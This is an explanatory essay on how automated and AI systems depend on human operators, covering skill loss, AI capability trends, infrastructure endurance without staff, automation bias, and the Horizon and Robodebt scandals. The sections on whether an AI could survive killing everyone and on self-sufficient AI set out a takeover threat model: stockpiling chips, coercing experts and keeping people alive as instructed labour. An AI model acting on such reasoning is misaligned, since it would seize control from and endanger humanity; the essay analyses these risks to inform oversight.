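New staff may never acquire the skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 52 mostly junior programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. The quiz tested what people had learned in one session, so it is weak evidence about the effects of years of work, but a maintainer who can't find errors can't take over from an AI system that has failed. Some programmers in the AI group did learn well, typically by asking the assistant for explanations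 as well as code.

### Whether AI can do the residual tasks

Dependence on human operators matters less if machines can also do the difficult tasks that automation has left to people. Bainbridge expected in 1983 that automated systems would always have substantial human involvement, but AI can now do much of the diagnosis and repair that designers then had to leave to people.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this with the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on harder tasks with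 checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would pass 100 hours, the length of the hard repair in the earlier example, about seven months later. A 100-hour outage may involve much less than 100 hours of work, so AI might already be able to handle some outages of that length.

The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a horizon of 27 hours, that gives a range of about 12 to 62 hours. Equal proportional increases in the horizon may also not be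 equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A success rate of 50% would be unacceptable for many repairs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring a 99% horizon accurately would require many more tasks, and very short ones. METR expects the trend at high reliability to be similar, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. Reliability matters more when a failed attempt does damage. If an agent can restart a server, check the result and try something else, at least one of five independent attempts at 50% will succeed 97% of the time. But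 the attempts may not be independent, because a model that misdiagnoses a fault once may do so every time. Some attempts also make things worse, as when Knight's technicians removed the correct code from seven servers.

AI is also weaker where nobody can quickly check the result. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are improving here too, from "clearly below the bar" a year ago to "borderline above the bar" for the newest. In maintenance, anyone can check within seconds whether a payment system is running again, so AI will probably take over much of the emergency repair that Bainbridge thought would stay with people. It is much harder to check whether a fix will cause trouble for somebody else's software next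 year.

METR did not test AI on live systems, so its results may not carry over to them. OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on work its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates of METR-style horizons for the same models. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as in Google's. The estimates come from a general index of AI ability rather than direct tests, so the exact ratios are doubtful. But even a gap a tenth that size would mean the benchmark greatly overstates AI's ability to do everyday work, which often depends on information nobody has written down. At the observed doubling time, a threefold gap would put AI's performance on real work about six months behind its benchmark performance, and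 a 33-fold gap about a year and a half behind, if both improve at the same pace. Naam argues that performance on real work is improving more slowly.

Direct evidence of agents repairing live systems unaided is scarcer than evidence from tests. In an outage like T2's in February 2025, an agent might diagnose the fault correctly in minutes but still have to wait for someone with the authority to risk switching to the backup site.

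Maintaining old code used to be among the safest kinds of residual work, because few people could read it. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) describes a test by the research organisation Epoch AI in which AI models rebuilt entire programs without seeing the original source code. A bank could have its old ledger software rebuilt the same way, and the one technician who understands it would lose most of her leverage. A copy made this way reproduces only the behaviour that someone tests. It would omit a forgotten function like Power Peg, and that omission would have helped Knight, but it might also omit a rule that the bank applies once every ten years. Somebody would also have to determine which of the old program's oddities were mistakes and which were deliberate.

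### Proofs in place of inspection

The hardest problem Bainbridge raised was that people cannot check a computer that decides faster and better than they do. In software, mathematical proof offers a partial solution. Programmers usually test code by running it on many inputs, which cannot rule out an error on an input they did not try. Formal verification proves that the code has a given property on every input the proof covers. It has been rare because it takes much expert work. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

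Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The researchers started from existing fuzz tests, programs that feed a library many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. They turned each test into a precise claim that no permitted input would cause a crash, and Claude proved the claim. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that in the process Claude found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed and prepared fixes for them. One of the bugs was a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured documents.

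The proofs come to about 180 million lines. No person will ever read them, and nobody needs to, because a small, separate program checks every step. Before the project, Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI model writes nonsense, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Maintainers can trust the result without trusting the model or being as capable as it is.

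People who rely on a proof still have to know what it covers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs concern 239 places where a test feeds data into a library, with inputs under 64 megabytes and a simplified model of the processor and operating system. The test programs do one thing at a time, so proofs of this kind would not have ruled out the AWS outage, in which two programs interfered with each other. Nor does a proof that a bank's software never crashes show that the software leaves protected welfare money alone. Kleppmann expected the difficult work to move from writing proofs to specifying what they should prove.

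### Skill, physical access and law

People therefore keep residual tasks for different reasons, and the reason determines how long a task is likely to stay with them.

| Task | Why people still do it | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault in a payment system | Skill | Better AI agents with access to the system |
| Replacing a broken part or joining a cut undersea cable | Physical access | Robots, or spare equipment already in place |
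| Releasing money from the Spanish courts' deposit account | Law | A vote in parliament |
| Choosing which websites a PHP fix may break | Skill, and responsibility to the owners | Maintainers handing the choice to AI |

Skill gives a task the least protection from automation, because the length of checkable tasks that AI can complete doubles several times a year. Physical work changes more slowly, because someone has to build and install the machines. Better software can still reduce it. After the CrowdStrike failure, technicians had to visit computers that a different design might have let them repair remotely. Law can protect a task regardless of what AI can do, until legislators change the law. AI progress therefore affects a Spanish clerk's leverage much less than the leverage of a technician who understands old code.

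The law can also reserve a task for a person after automation has removed the practice that made her good at it. Suppose software prepares every undisputed rent claim, and the law still requires a clerk to approve each one. In time she may approve whatever the software proposes. A court could apply Bainbridge's remedy by having clerks process some claims from the beginning without the software's draft. With 10,000 undisputed claims a year, a 2% share would be 200, or about four a week. This would take staff time and slow decisions on those claims, but the court would learn how often its clerks and its software disagree.

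## How long institutions could run with the people gone

When Ireland's main banks closed in 1970, shopkeepers and publicans were still at work and found ways to do without the banks. An epidemic takes some people away from every workplace at once, so fewer outsiders are free to fill in. Planners learned something about such partial absences in 2020. Nobody has seen what happens to these institutions when everyone is gone, so estimates depend on how long engineers think the machines would run untended.

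### Living at the control room

Thirty-seven employees of NYISO, which coordinates New York State's electricity grid, volunteered to live at its two control centres and moved in on 23 March 2020. They were 31 grid operators, two managers, two facilities workers and two caterers, according to *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026). They slept in trailers for eight weeks, with one group working nights at the primary centre and the other working days at the second. Demand for electricity was unusually low, which can make voltage spike, so the operators spent much of their time keeping voltage down.

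Control rooms are vulnerable because operators work close together and few other people can do the job. One infection can put a whole crew in quarantine. Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, in *Developing back-up plans to protect vital sectors in catastrophic pandemics*, report that an energy company without a plan could run out of operators in a few weeks. If 30 operators work in five crews of six, two infections in different crews would send 12 people home, or 40% of the operators. EPRI, an electricity research institute, gives a 40% loss of control-room operators as an example of a threshold at which power plants have started keeping staff on site.

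American planners use the same figure for the whole workforce. According to DHS's *Pandemic Impacts to Lifeline Critical Infrastructure* (2015), a 2006 national plan told employers to assume that up to 40% of staff would be absent for up to two weeks, including people caring for someone else or afraid to come in. NERC, which oversees the reliability of North America's grid, assumed in its advisory *Responding to a Pandemic Outbreak* (2009) that 40% or more would be absent in the worst week of a severe wave and 20% during the rest of it. NERC suggested postponing less urgent work but warned that companies cannot defer maintenance indefinitely.

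Some industries would not keep running through the worst week of a severe epidemic. *Models for managing the impact of an epidemic* (2015) says that refineries would have to shut down after losing 30% of their staff, and that about 90% of the staff at water treatment plants are critical to keeping them running. These are predictions, and the 2020 pandemic was milder than the one the planners had in mind. Even so, Mulhall and colleagues report that a third of American water utilities had staff shortages during it that affected their operations.

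### A task that people must do in person

Some work is deliberately designed to require people to be physically present. The domain name system (DNS) has a master key that lets computers check that the addresses it returns are genuine. Four times a year, ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system, holds a ceremony where staff and outside experts use the key to produce three months of digital signatures. ICANN chose experts from around the world so that no small group could easily misuse the key.

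In April 2020 many of the participants needed for the ceremony that signs the DNS root's keys could not travel. Without a ceremony, computers that check DNS signatures would have begun rejecting even correct answers in July, and ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) predicted "widespread DNS resolution failure globally". ICANN's board approved four options in order of preference: a normal ceremony, one with only American participants, one with only staff from the Los Angeles area, and, as a last resort, asking operators everywhere to switch off signature checking.

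ICANN used the third option. Its *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* describes a plan in which seven people would be on site and the outside experts would take part online, after handing over the secure items they normally keep. The seven would produce nine months of signatures so that nobody had to meet again that year. This protected the service by weakening a safeguard against collusion, because ICANN's own staff now held items that outsiders had held. The board acknowledged that this might reduce trust, and it kept an independent auditor and a public video stream.

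### Electricity, cooling and networks

In *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, an answer to a reader of the website The Straight Dope, the engineer Una considers what would happen if the people running North America's power plants disappeared within a few hours. Coal plants would be among the first to stop. Bulldozers push coal from an outdoor pile onto a conveyor, which fills bunkers above the burners. Without drivers for the bulldozers, a plant might start losing power in two to four hours. Operators also have to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours on average.

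As plants shut down, the grid becomes unstable, and automatic protection disconnects more of it. In the blackout of August 2003, more than 265 power plants stopped within hours, even though operators were working throughout. The operators kept an isolated area of western New York running and later used it to restart the rest. Una expected that without operators, scattered blackouts would begin within four to six hours and a blackout would cover most of the United States and Canada within 24. With some warning, staff could keep parts of the grid running much longer by splitting it into independent sections and cutting off some districts.

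This is one engineer's guess, made when coal produced about 51% of American electricity. Coal's share has since fallen below a fifth, and wind turbines and solar panels need no fuel deliveries. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) also says that plants burning fossil fuels would stop within 24 hours, but it cites no source, so the figure may not be independent.

Much communications equipment has its own backup power. In *Puerto Rico just lost internet?*, Donelan (2017) gave other network engineers a rough list of how long that power lasts, warning that every provider is different.

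| Untended equipment | Rough time until it stops | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood network box | 1–4 hours on batteries | Donelan |
| Mobile phone tower | 8–12 hours on batteries, longer if it has a generator | Donelan |
| Coal power plant | 12–18 hours | Una |
| Gas pipeline | 1–3 days before it loses pressure | Una |
| Nuclear power plant | A few days to a week | Una |
| Large data centre | 3–14 days on diesel | Donelan |
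| Hydroelectric plant | Days or weeks | Una |
| Landing station for an undersea cable | About 30 days on diesel | Donelan |

The diesel figures hold only if the generators start and keep running with nobody checking the oil. National Geographic reports that most emergency generators at places like hospitals would last no more than a day or two untended. It also argues that a small local grid with solar panels, batteries and automatic controls could run by itself for weeks or possibly years. The article was promoting such grids, but it is right that they need no fuel deliveries.

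A data centre can overheat within minutes if its cooling stops while its servers keep running. This can happen in a power cut, because batteries usually power the servers but often not the cooling. In *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage*, a paper from the equipment maker Schneider Electric, Lin, Zhang and VanGilder calculated that the temperature could easily rise by 5°C a minute. In their simulation of a small, heavily loaded room, every part was too hot after about five minutes. Denser equipment leaves less time. Mission Critical's *Maintaining cooling in a hot crisis* gives three minutes before servers shut down at 5 kilowatts per cabinet and less than one minute at 10.

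Repair staff cannot always react that fast either. Data Center Knowledge's *How Much Time, Once the Cooling Fails?* reports that when the cooling failed at the hosting company Hosting365, the temperature rose by about 2°C a minute. Staff found the cause within 10 minutes and replaced the burnt-out fuses within 20, but by then servers had begun shutting down and staff had switched off the rest. They could at least restart the servers afterwards.

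People also cause such failures. In November 2025, an overheated data centre near Chicago stopped CME Group's futures exchanges for about ten hours. The data centre's owner told Bloomberg that staff and contractors had not followed the procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather (Energy Connects, *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, 2025). According to Carrier Management (2025), the first repair attempts made the problem worse, and the site lacked automation that could have overridden the mistakes. CME had a second site near New York but decided against the complicated process of switching to it.

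An empty data centre would avoid that kind of mistake. Mulhall and colleagues cite a survey that linked more than 70% of data centre outages to human error, so an automated site might run untended for longer than its outage record suggests. But the staff near Chicago were changing the towers' settings to prepare for winter, and an empty site would need another way to do that.

Networks would still have problems even with power and cooling. AWS's 2025 outage began when automation deleted an address record and could not restore it. DNS signatures would also expire. The April 2020 signing ceremony was due to cover the quarter starting in July, so if everyone had disappeared the day after a normal ceremony, the signatures would have lasted about five months.

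### What spare components can do

Suppose a component meets a fault that needs a person once in 100,000 hours, or about every 11 years. A system that needs all 1,000 such components meets one far more often:

100,000 / 1,000 = 100 hours

If faults occur at a constant rate, averaging one every 100 hours, the chance that the system runs for a day without one is e^(−24/100), or 79%. The chance falls to 19% for a week and to less than one in 1,000 for 30 days. Components that each seem very reliable can therefore form a system that needs attention about twice a week.

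Redundancy changes this greatly. Suppose each component has an identical partner that takes over automatically, so the system stops only when both members of a pair have failed. If nobody repairs anything, the chance that all 1,000 pairs are still working after t hours is:

(1 − (1 − e^(−t/100,000))²)^1,000

The last row of the table assumes instead that a technician takes a day on average to replace each broken component.

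| Arrangement | Still running after 30 days | Still running after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 single components, no repair | 0.07% | Practically 0% |
| 1,000 pairs, no repair | 95% | 0.09% |
| 1,000 pairs, with repair | 99.7% | 96% |

Spare parts make a large difference in the first month, but without repair the system almost certainly stops within the year. The technician has very little to do in any one week, since the 2,000 components produce only about one fault every two days, and none is urgent. By fixing the first fault in a pair, she keeps the second from stopping the system.

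These figures assume that components fail independently, which is often false. A power cut stops both members of every pair, and in the T2 outage the backup mechanism failed at the same time as the part it was supposed to replace.

AI data centres can tolerate more failures because many of their chips are interchangeable. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) examined two and a half years of errors in the chips of Delta, a large AI system, and projected that bigger systems would need 5% to 20% spare capacity to cope with failures. Without people to replace broken chips, that reserve would shrink. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that such a chip lasts about five to seven years.

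### Could an AI survive killing everyone?

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. In a blog post, AI Impacts accepted that humanity could lose like this but argued that the AI would lose too, because it needs people to run power plants, replace broken parts and make new chips. Chips come from one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Each step depends on a few companies in different regions, and much of what their engineers know is not written down.

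A very capable AI might be able to do all of this work itself, but the post argues that it could not be confident of this without trying, so it would be risking its future on untested skills. It could practise first, but people would notice an AI running a chip factory or a power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. It might instead persuade or force experts to work for it until it had learned enough, though it would need a great many of them, in many countries. The post acknowledges that these risks would not deter an AI that didn't care about its own survival, but adds that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize power.

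One reader complained that the post overstated the difficulties because it never tried to solve them from the AI's side. Some partial solutions are easy to find. Solar panels and batteries would replace fuel deliveries, and a warehouse of unused chips would give the AI time to learn how to make more.

The point about detection is also doubtful. In *Self-sufficient AI*, a post from her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate their own production as soon as AI can do the work. If its owners were paying for it to practise, an AI would not have to do so in secret. The supply-chain argument therefore gives an AI with long-term goals a good reason to wait before killing everyone, but it does not show that people would recognise the danger in time. It also does not apply to an AI that takes power and keeps people alive to work.

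### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, proposed self-sufficient AI as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence". Self-sufficient AI systems would have enough machines and infrastructure to maintain and expand themselves without human labour. Her test is whether the systems could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair power plants, mine quartz, turn it into chips, and eventually find new materials and sources of energy.

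The definition depends on what AI is doing as well as what it can do. If people still maintained all the power plants, an AI that knew how to maintain them might not get enough robots in place before the grid failed. Cotra also expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure how easily the remaining people could be replaced.

Cotra thinks that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. They explain why they disagree in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine Asterisk.

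Cotra and Lee disagree about what is wrong with today's humanoid robots. Cotra thinks the main problem is their "brains", and that better AI could quickly make many existing bodies useful because companies already build thousands of them. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate, especially the hands, which cannot feel and adjust their grip as a person's can. METR's time horizons have grown quickly, which supports Cotra's argument about AI, but they come mostly from software tasks, so they are not evidence about hands.

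Lee's stronger argument is that a human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot may need repair after a few days. If a robot works for 100 hours between breakdowns and another robot needs 20 hours to fix it, a fifth of all the robots' labour goes into repairs. If each repair takes 100 hours, the robots have no time for anything else. Cotra suggested that once good robots exist, forecasters could extrapolate their production as they do for solar panels. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably, but he thinks reliability is much harder to forecast. He pointed to delivery robots that seemed to work well six years earlier and were still not everywhere.

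Lee also asked how long the rest of humanity would need to restart the world's chip factories if all their employees vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thought it might take decades, because thousands of people know which settings prevent which problems on particular machines. Cotra replied that companies may already have trained AI on this knowledge by then, because automating the work is profitable, or that AI may have become good enough at learning by trial and error to rediscover it. Rediscovery would take time, and an AI relearning chip-making after everyone was gone would need reliable power and cooling throughout, so robots would have to be running the grid already.

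Cotra allows for a very different route, in which highly intelligent AI invents tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee didn't rule this out but thought it might take decades to develop. Cotra's shorter forecast depends partly on how fast an AI far more intelligent than people could make such discoveries, and nobody has a trend from which to extrapolate that speed.

Cotra would expect a later date if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years, while Lee would expect an earlier one if the number of humanoid robots rose quickly, even if their hands were still poor. Cotra also wants someone to count how many people AI now depends on, and guesses tens of millions. Such counts are hard to make. Mulhall and colleagues' estimate of how many American workers are vital to basic services ranges from 10 million to 45 million.

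### When AI gives the instructions

Cotra and Lee also discussed an earlier, weaker milestone, at which people would still do physical work but would no longer need to understand it. They would wear cameras and earpieces, and an AI would tell them what to do. Lee thought an AI could run a whole society this way at least a decade before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost.

Cotra thought millions of robots might need only thousands of people to help them, but Lee thought they would need far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the tasks left to people are spread around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile. Lee added that if only a thousand bodies were necessary, the AI could use unreliable robots and keep replacing them.

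Suppose an AI tells a technician at an electricity substation which cabinet to open and which cable to move. The grid would fail if nobody moved the cable, but she doesn't know why she is moving it, or whether this will restore power to a hospital or cut off a town. She lacks even the first part of control, the ability to find out what the institution does.

She also has little leverage because, unlike the bank technician who understands old code, she has no rare knowledge to withhold. The AI supplies the knowledge, so anyone who can do the manual work can replace her. The AI may depend completely on human labour without depending much on any particular person, as slave owners did in Weber's example. Cotra similarly argues that AI could keep firm control of the world while it still needed people for important physical tasks.

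If millions of these workers stopped together, they could shut down the power plants and mines, but they would soon suffer from it themselves. National Geographic reports that during a blackout in southern California, San Diego's sewage pumps backed up in less than 12 hours. A long power cut can also stop the water supply, and a data centre with two weeks of diesel might keep running for longer than a city could cope without water. The workers' leverage would depend on whether they could keep their own essential services going while withholding labour from the AI.

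An AI that needs tens of millions of workers also needs farms, hospitals and schools to support them. This gives it a reason to keep much of society going, though it would not give the workers a say in what the AI did. Cotra worries about the number falling to thousands or hundreds, because an AI could then rely on a small group that it had coerced or that had joined it willingly.

Lee hoped that people would not put up with such an arrangement. They might well refuse if someone proposed it for a whole society, but it could also develop one job at a time, through instructions that are each reasonable. After the CrowdStrike failure in 2024, technicians around the world followed the same steps to delete one faulty file. They had good reason to, and the technician at the substation would usually think she did too.

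## Staff who remain but no longer decide

A technician who moves cables on an AI's instructions has no formal say in what the electricity grid does, whereas many clerks, caseworkers and doctors have the formal power to reject whatever their software proposes. That power is nominal if they approve nearly everything without checking it.

### Why approving is easier than checking

Suppose software at the tenant's bank proposes 300 transfers a day, and an employee needs ten minutes to check one properly. Checking them all would take 50 hours. In an eight-hour day she has 96 seconds for each, which is enough to read the proposal but not to look up both customers with the same name. If 1% of the proposals are wrong, she has to check 100 on average to find one mistake, which takes nearly 17 hours. If she did check each one properly, a manager who counts completed transfers would see about 100 in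 two days instead of 600.

Software also determines what a judge sees. *The Chancellor Trap* compares this with Tang China, where palace eunuchs who carried documents to the emperor came to decide which reports he read first. If news of a famine reached him after he had approved a military campaign, it could not affect that decision. Many AI tools search a large archive and show only the few documents they score as most relevant. A judge who reads every document on her screen still won't know about a precedent that scored slightly too low. The paper proposes that such tools record which documents they found but left out, and why, so that auditors can look for patterns.

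Employees also have to think about blame. Someone who overrides the software and turns out to be wrong must explain why she ignored it, but if she approves a bad proposal from the software, she can say that her colleagues would have done the same.

### How far the Ming comparison goes

The paper's main comparison is with the Ming emperors, who relied on their secretaries' drafts. The Hongwu Emperor had abolished the post of prime minister in 1380 to keep all executive power for himself, but no one person could deal with everything the provinces sent, so the drafts became necessary. The strongest part of the comparison is that a ruler who insisted on making every decision ended up making few of them.

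The Wanli Emperor, who reigned from 1572 to 1620, left petitions unanswered and posts vacant for years during a dispute with his officials over which son should succeed him. Although he could not make them accept his choice, they could not govern normally without his approval. The claim in the Ming dynasty's official history that the emperor approved whatever his secretaries proposed is therefore too sweeping.

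An emperor could change the procedure, but a bank employee has to work with the one her managers chose. When her authority exists only in name, the power to decide passes to whoever sets the software's rules and defaults, possibly a manager or a supplier.

Software is also easier to check than the comparison with an emperor's secretary suggests. A bank can run it overnight on 1,000 old cases and compare its decisions with the right answers, which an emperor could not do with a secretary. The bank can also run the same case twice, changing only the customer's name, to see whether the result changes.

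### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied people estimating the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. It counted a case as automation bias only if the participant's own estimate was right, the AI's was wrong, and the participant's answer after seeing the AI's was also wrong. This excludes mistakes participants would have made without the AI.

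In 2025 Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73%, against 85% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 21). The sample is small, but the doctors had more training in AI than most staff will get.

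The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. The finding about extra work is the closest experimental parallel to the bank employee's problem.

Showing staff the reasons for a suggestion may not help much when the suggestion is wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice reduced clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points without visual explanations of the advice and 9 with them. That system was not a language model. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), language models' fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible.

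People also ignore good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, also described in *AI Consilium*, the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses. Doctors scored 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored much higher. In a 2026 trial, AI advice improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI were not clearly better than AI alone. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people using a chatbot to search for information both ignored good advice and followed bad advice. Those who trusted the chatbot more were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

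Telling staff to be more sceptical would cause mistakes wherever the software is better than they are. A hospital that cared only about average accuracy might reasonably tell its doctors to follow the AI. More patients would get the right diagnosis, but fewer doctors would be able to notice if an update made the software worse.

One way to test whether staff still decide is to insert wrong proposals among the software's and count how many they catch. Airports do something similar when they show security screeners images of bags with fake weapons in them. The number of proposals that staff reject is a poorer measure, because a low number could simply mean that the software is good.

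### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a case where the person nearest an automated system takes the blame for its failure despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the same way, the person who takes the blame protects the system and the organisation behind it.

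*The Chancellor Trap* gives the example of *Mata v. Avianca*, an American lawsuit in which a lawyer filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The court punished the lawyer in 2023, and ChatGPT's maker faced no penalty. This is a weak example, because the lawyer chose to use ChatGPT and could have looked up the cases in a few minutes. The bank employee with 96 seconds per order is a much better example. It is fair to blame a person for missing an error if she could have found it with the time and information her job gave her.

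### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999 Britain's Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu, in its branches. Software faults sometimes made Horizon show losses that had never happened. The postmasters, who ran branches under contract, lacked the time and information to check its figures. They had to pay for apparent losses, and the Post Office prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting.

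More than 900 people were wrongly prosecuted between 1999 and 2015, according to BCS (2025), the professional body for computing. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) concluded that courts had wrongly convicted many hundreds of people and that the Post Office had wrongly held thousands responsible for losses. Some victims went to prison or became bankrupt. About 10,000 people were eligible to claim compensation.

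Some Fujitsu employees discovered before the launch that Horizon could produce false data. The inquiry found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known this about the first version, which branches used until 2010. Postmasters complained almost from the beginning. In July 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office warned that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence in its prosecutions had not disclosed faults he knew about. The Post Office stopped prosecuting people based on Horizon data that autumn, but it kept defending the system and fought about 555 claimants in court until they won in 2019.

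The Post Office brought the cases itself in England and Wales, so its managers could have stopped the prosecutions at any time. Fujitsu's engineers could repair the faults but did not decide whom to prosecute. Judges and juries could have acquitted, but English law presumes that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise. A postmaster therefore had to cast doubt on a system that only the Post Office and Fujitsu could examine. BCS has called for a review of this presumption, and the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on it in 2025.

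The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has not yet explained why the warnings failed. It will publish its remaining volumes together, after the people it criticises have had a chance to respond, according to its website. The Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, admitted in its *We apologise unreservedly* that the organisation "did not listen to postmasters".

Members of Parliament took up the complaints, but the Post Office still insisted that its data was right. One likely reason is that each conviction made a fault harder to admit. In 2000 the Post Office would have had to correct some accounts, but by 2010 it would have had to concede that innocent people had gone to prison.

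### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, accused people of being overpaid welfare benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records and, unless they supplied other evidence, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. But the law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight.

Suppose a student earned $13,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits only in the second half, when she had no work. Averaging spreads her income over the whole year at $500 a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights in which she earned nothing. The system would then treat her as having underreported her income and issue a demand for some of the benefits back. Previously, a compliance officer would usually have looked at the mismatch and could have asked her employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, she had to prove that the debt was wrong, sometimes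 years later.

More than 400,000 people received unlawful debts. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) puts the sum involved at $2.4 billion.

A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 nevertheless said no change in the law was needed. The commission concluded that Scott Morrison, then the responsible minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had changed. Morrison rejects that finding.

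Frontline staff also told their managers that the debts were wrong. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and because the tribunal did not publish these rulings, other recipients could not use them. In 2018 an outside law firm advised that the method was unlawful, but officials left the advice as a draft. The government stopped relying on averaging in November 2019, after its solicitor-general had reached the same conclusion and a recipient had taken it to court.

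Ministers and department heads could have stopped the scheme at any point. Frontline staff could sometimes correct a single debt but not change the formula. Whoever received a warning could treat it as one person's case or an unfinished document. The government had also counted the expected savings in its budget, so anyone who took a warning seriously would have had to find the money elsewhere.

*The Chancellor Trap* argues that such schemes let officials avoid seeing the harm their policies do, and it tests a related idea on ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. When a country's online public services improved, a public database was less likely to record any AI failure in that country the following year. However, the clearest result depends on only six countries, and better services had no clear effect on the rate of recorded incidents. The paper also notes that well-run governments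 may make fewer mistakes. Robodebt and Horizon are better evidence that a system that seems trouble-free can be doing great harm, although two scandals cannot show how common this is.

### What blocks the drift towards automated control

A welfare agency can use the same kind of prediction to help people or to punish them. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, compared six American systems to learn why some had moved towards punishment. He recorded features such as the quality of appeals, when a person is involved and who bears the consequences of errors.

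Michigan's MiDAS system, introduced in 2013, automatically accused people of unemployment benefit fraud and demanded repayment with a penalty. It wrongly accused about 40,000 people. Los Angeles County instead uses predictions to find people at risk of becoming homeless and offer them help. If the prediction is wrong, the county helps someone who didn't need it. Dedyaev identified four conditions that kept the Los Angeles system from becoming punitive, and a fifth in a Washington State programme for young people leaving foster care:

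- The government bears the cost of errors, because the system cannot impose penalties.
- A person makes the decision using the prediction, instead of reviewing a decision the software has already made.
- No law makes a person's benefits depend on the software's output.
- Outside researchers keep evaluating the system.
- A law sets a supportive goal, such as reducing homelessness.

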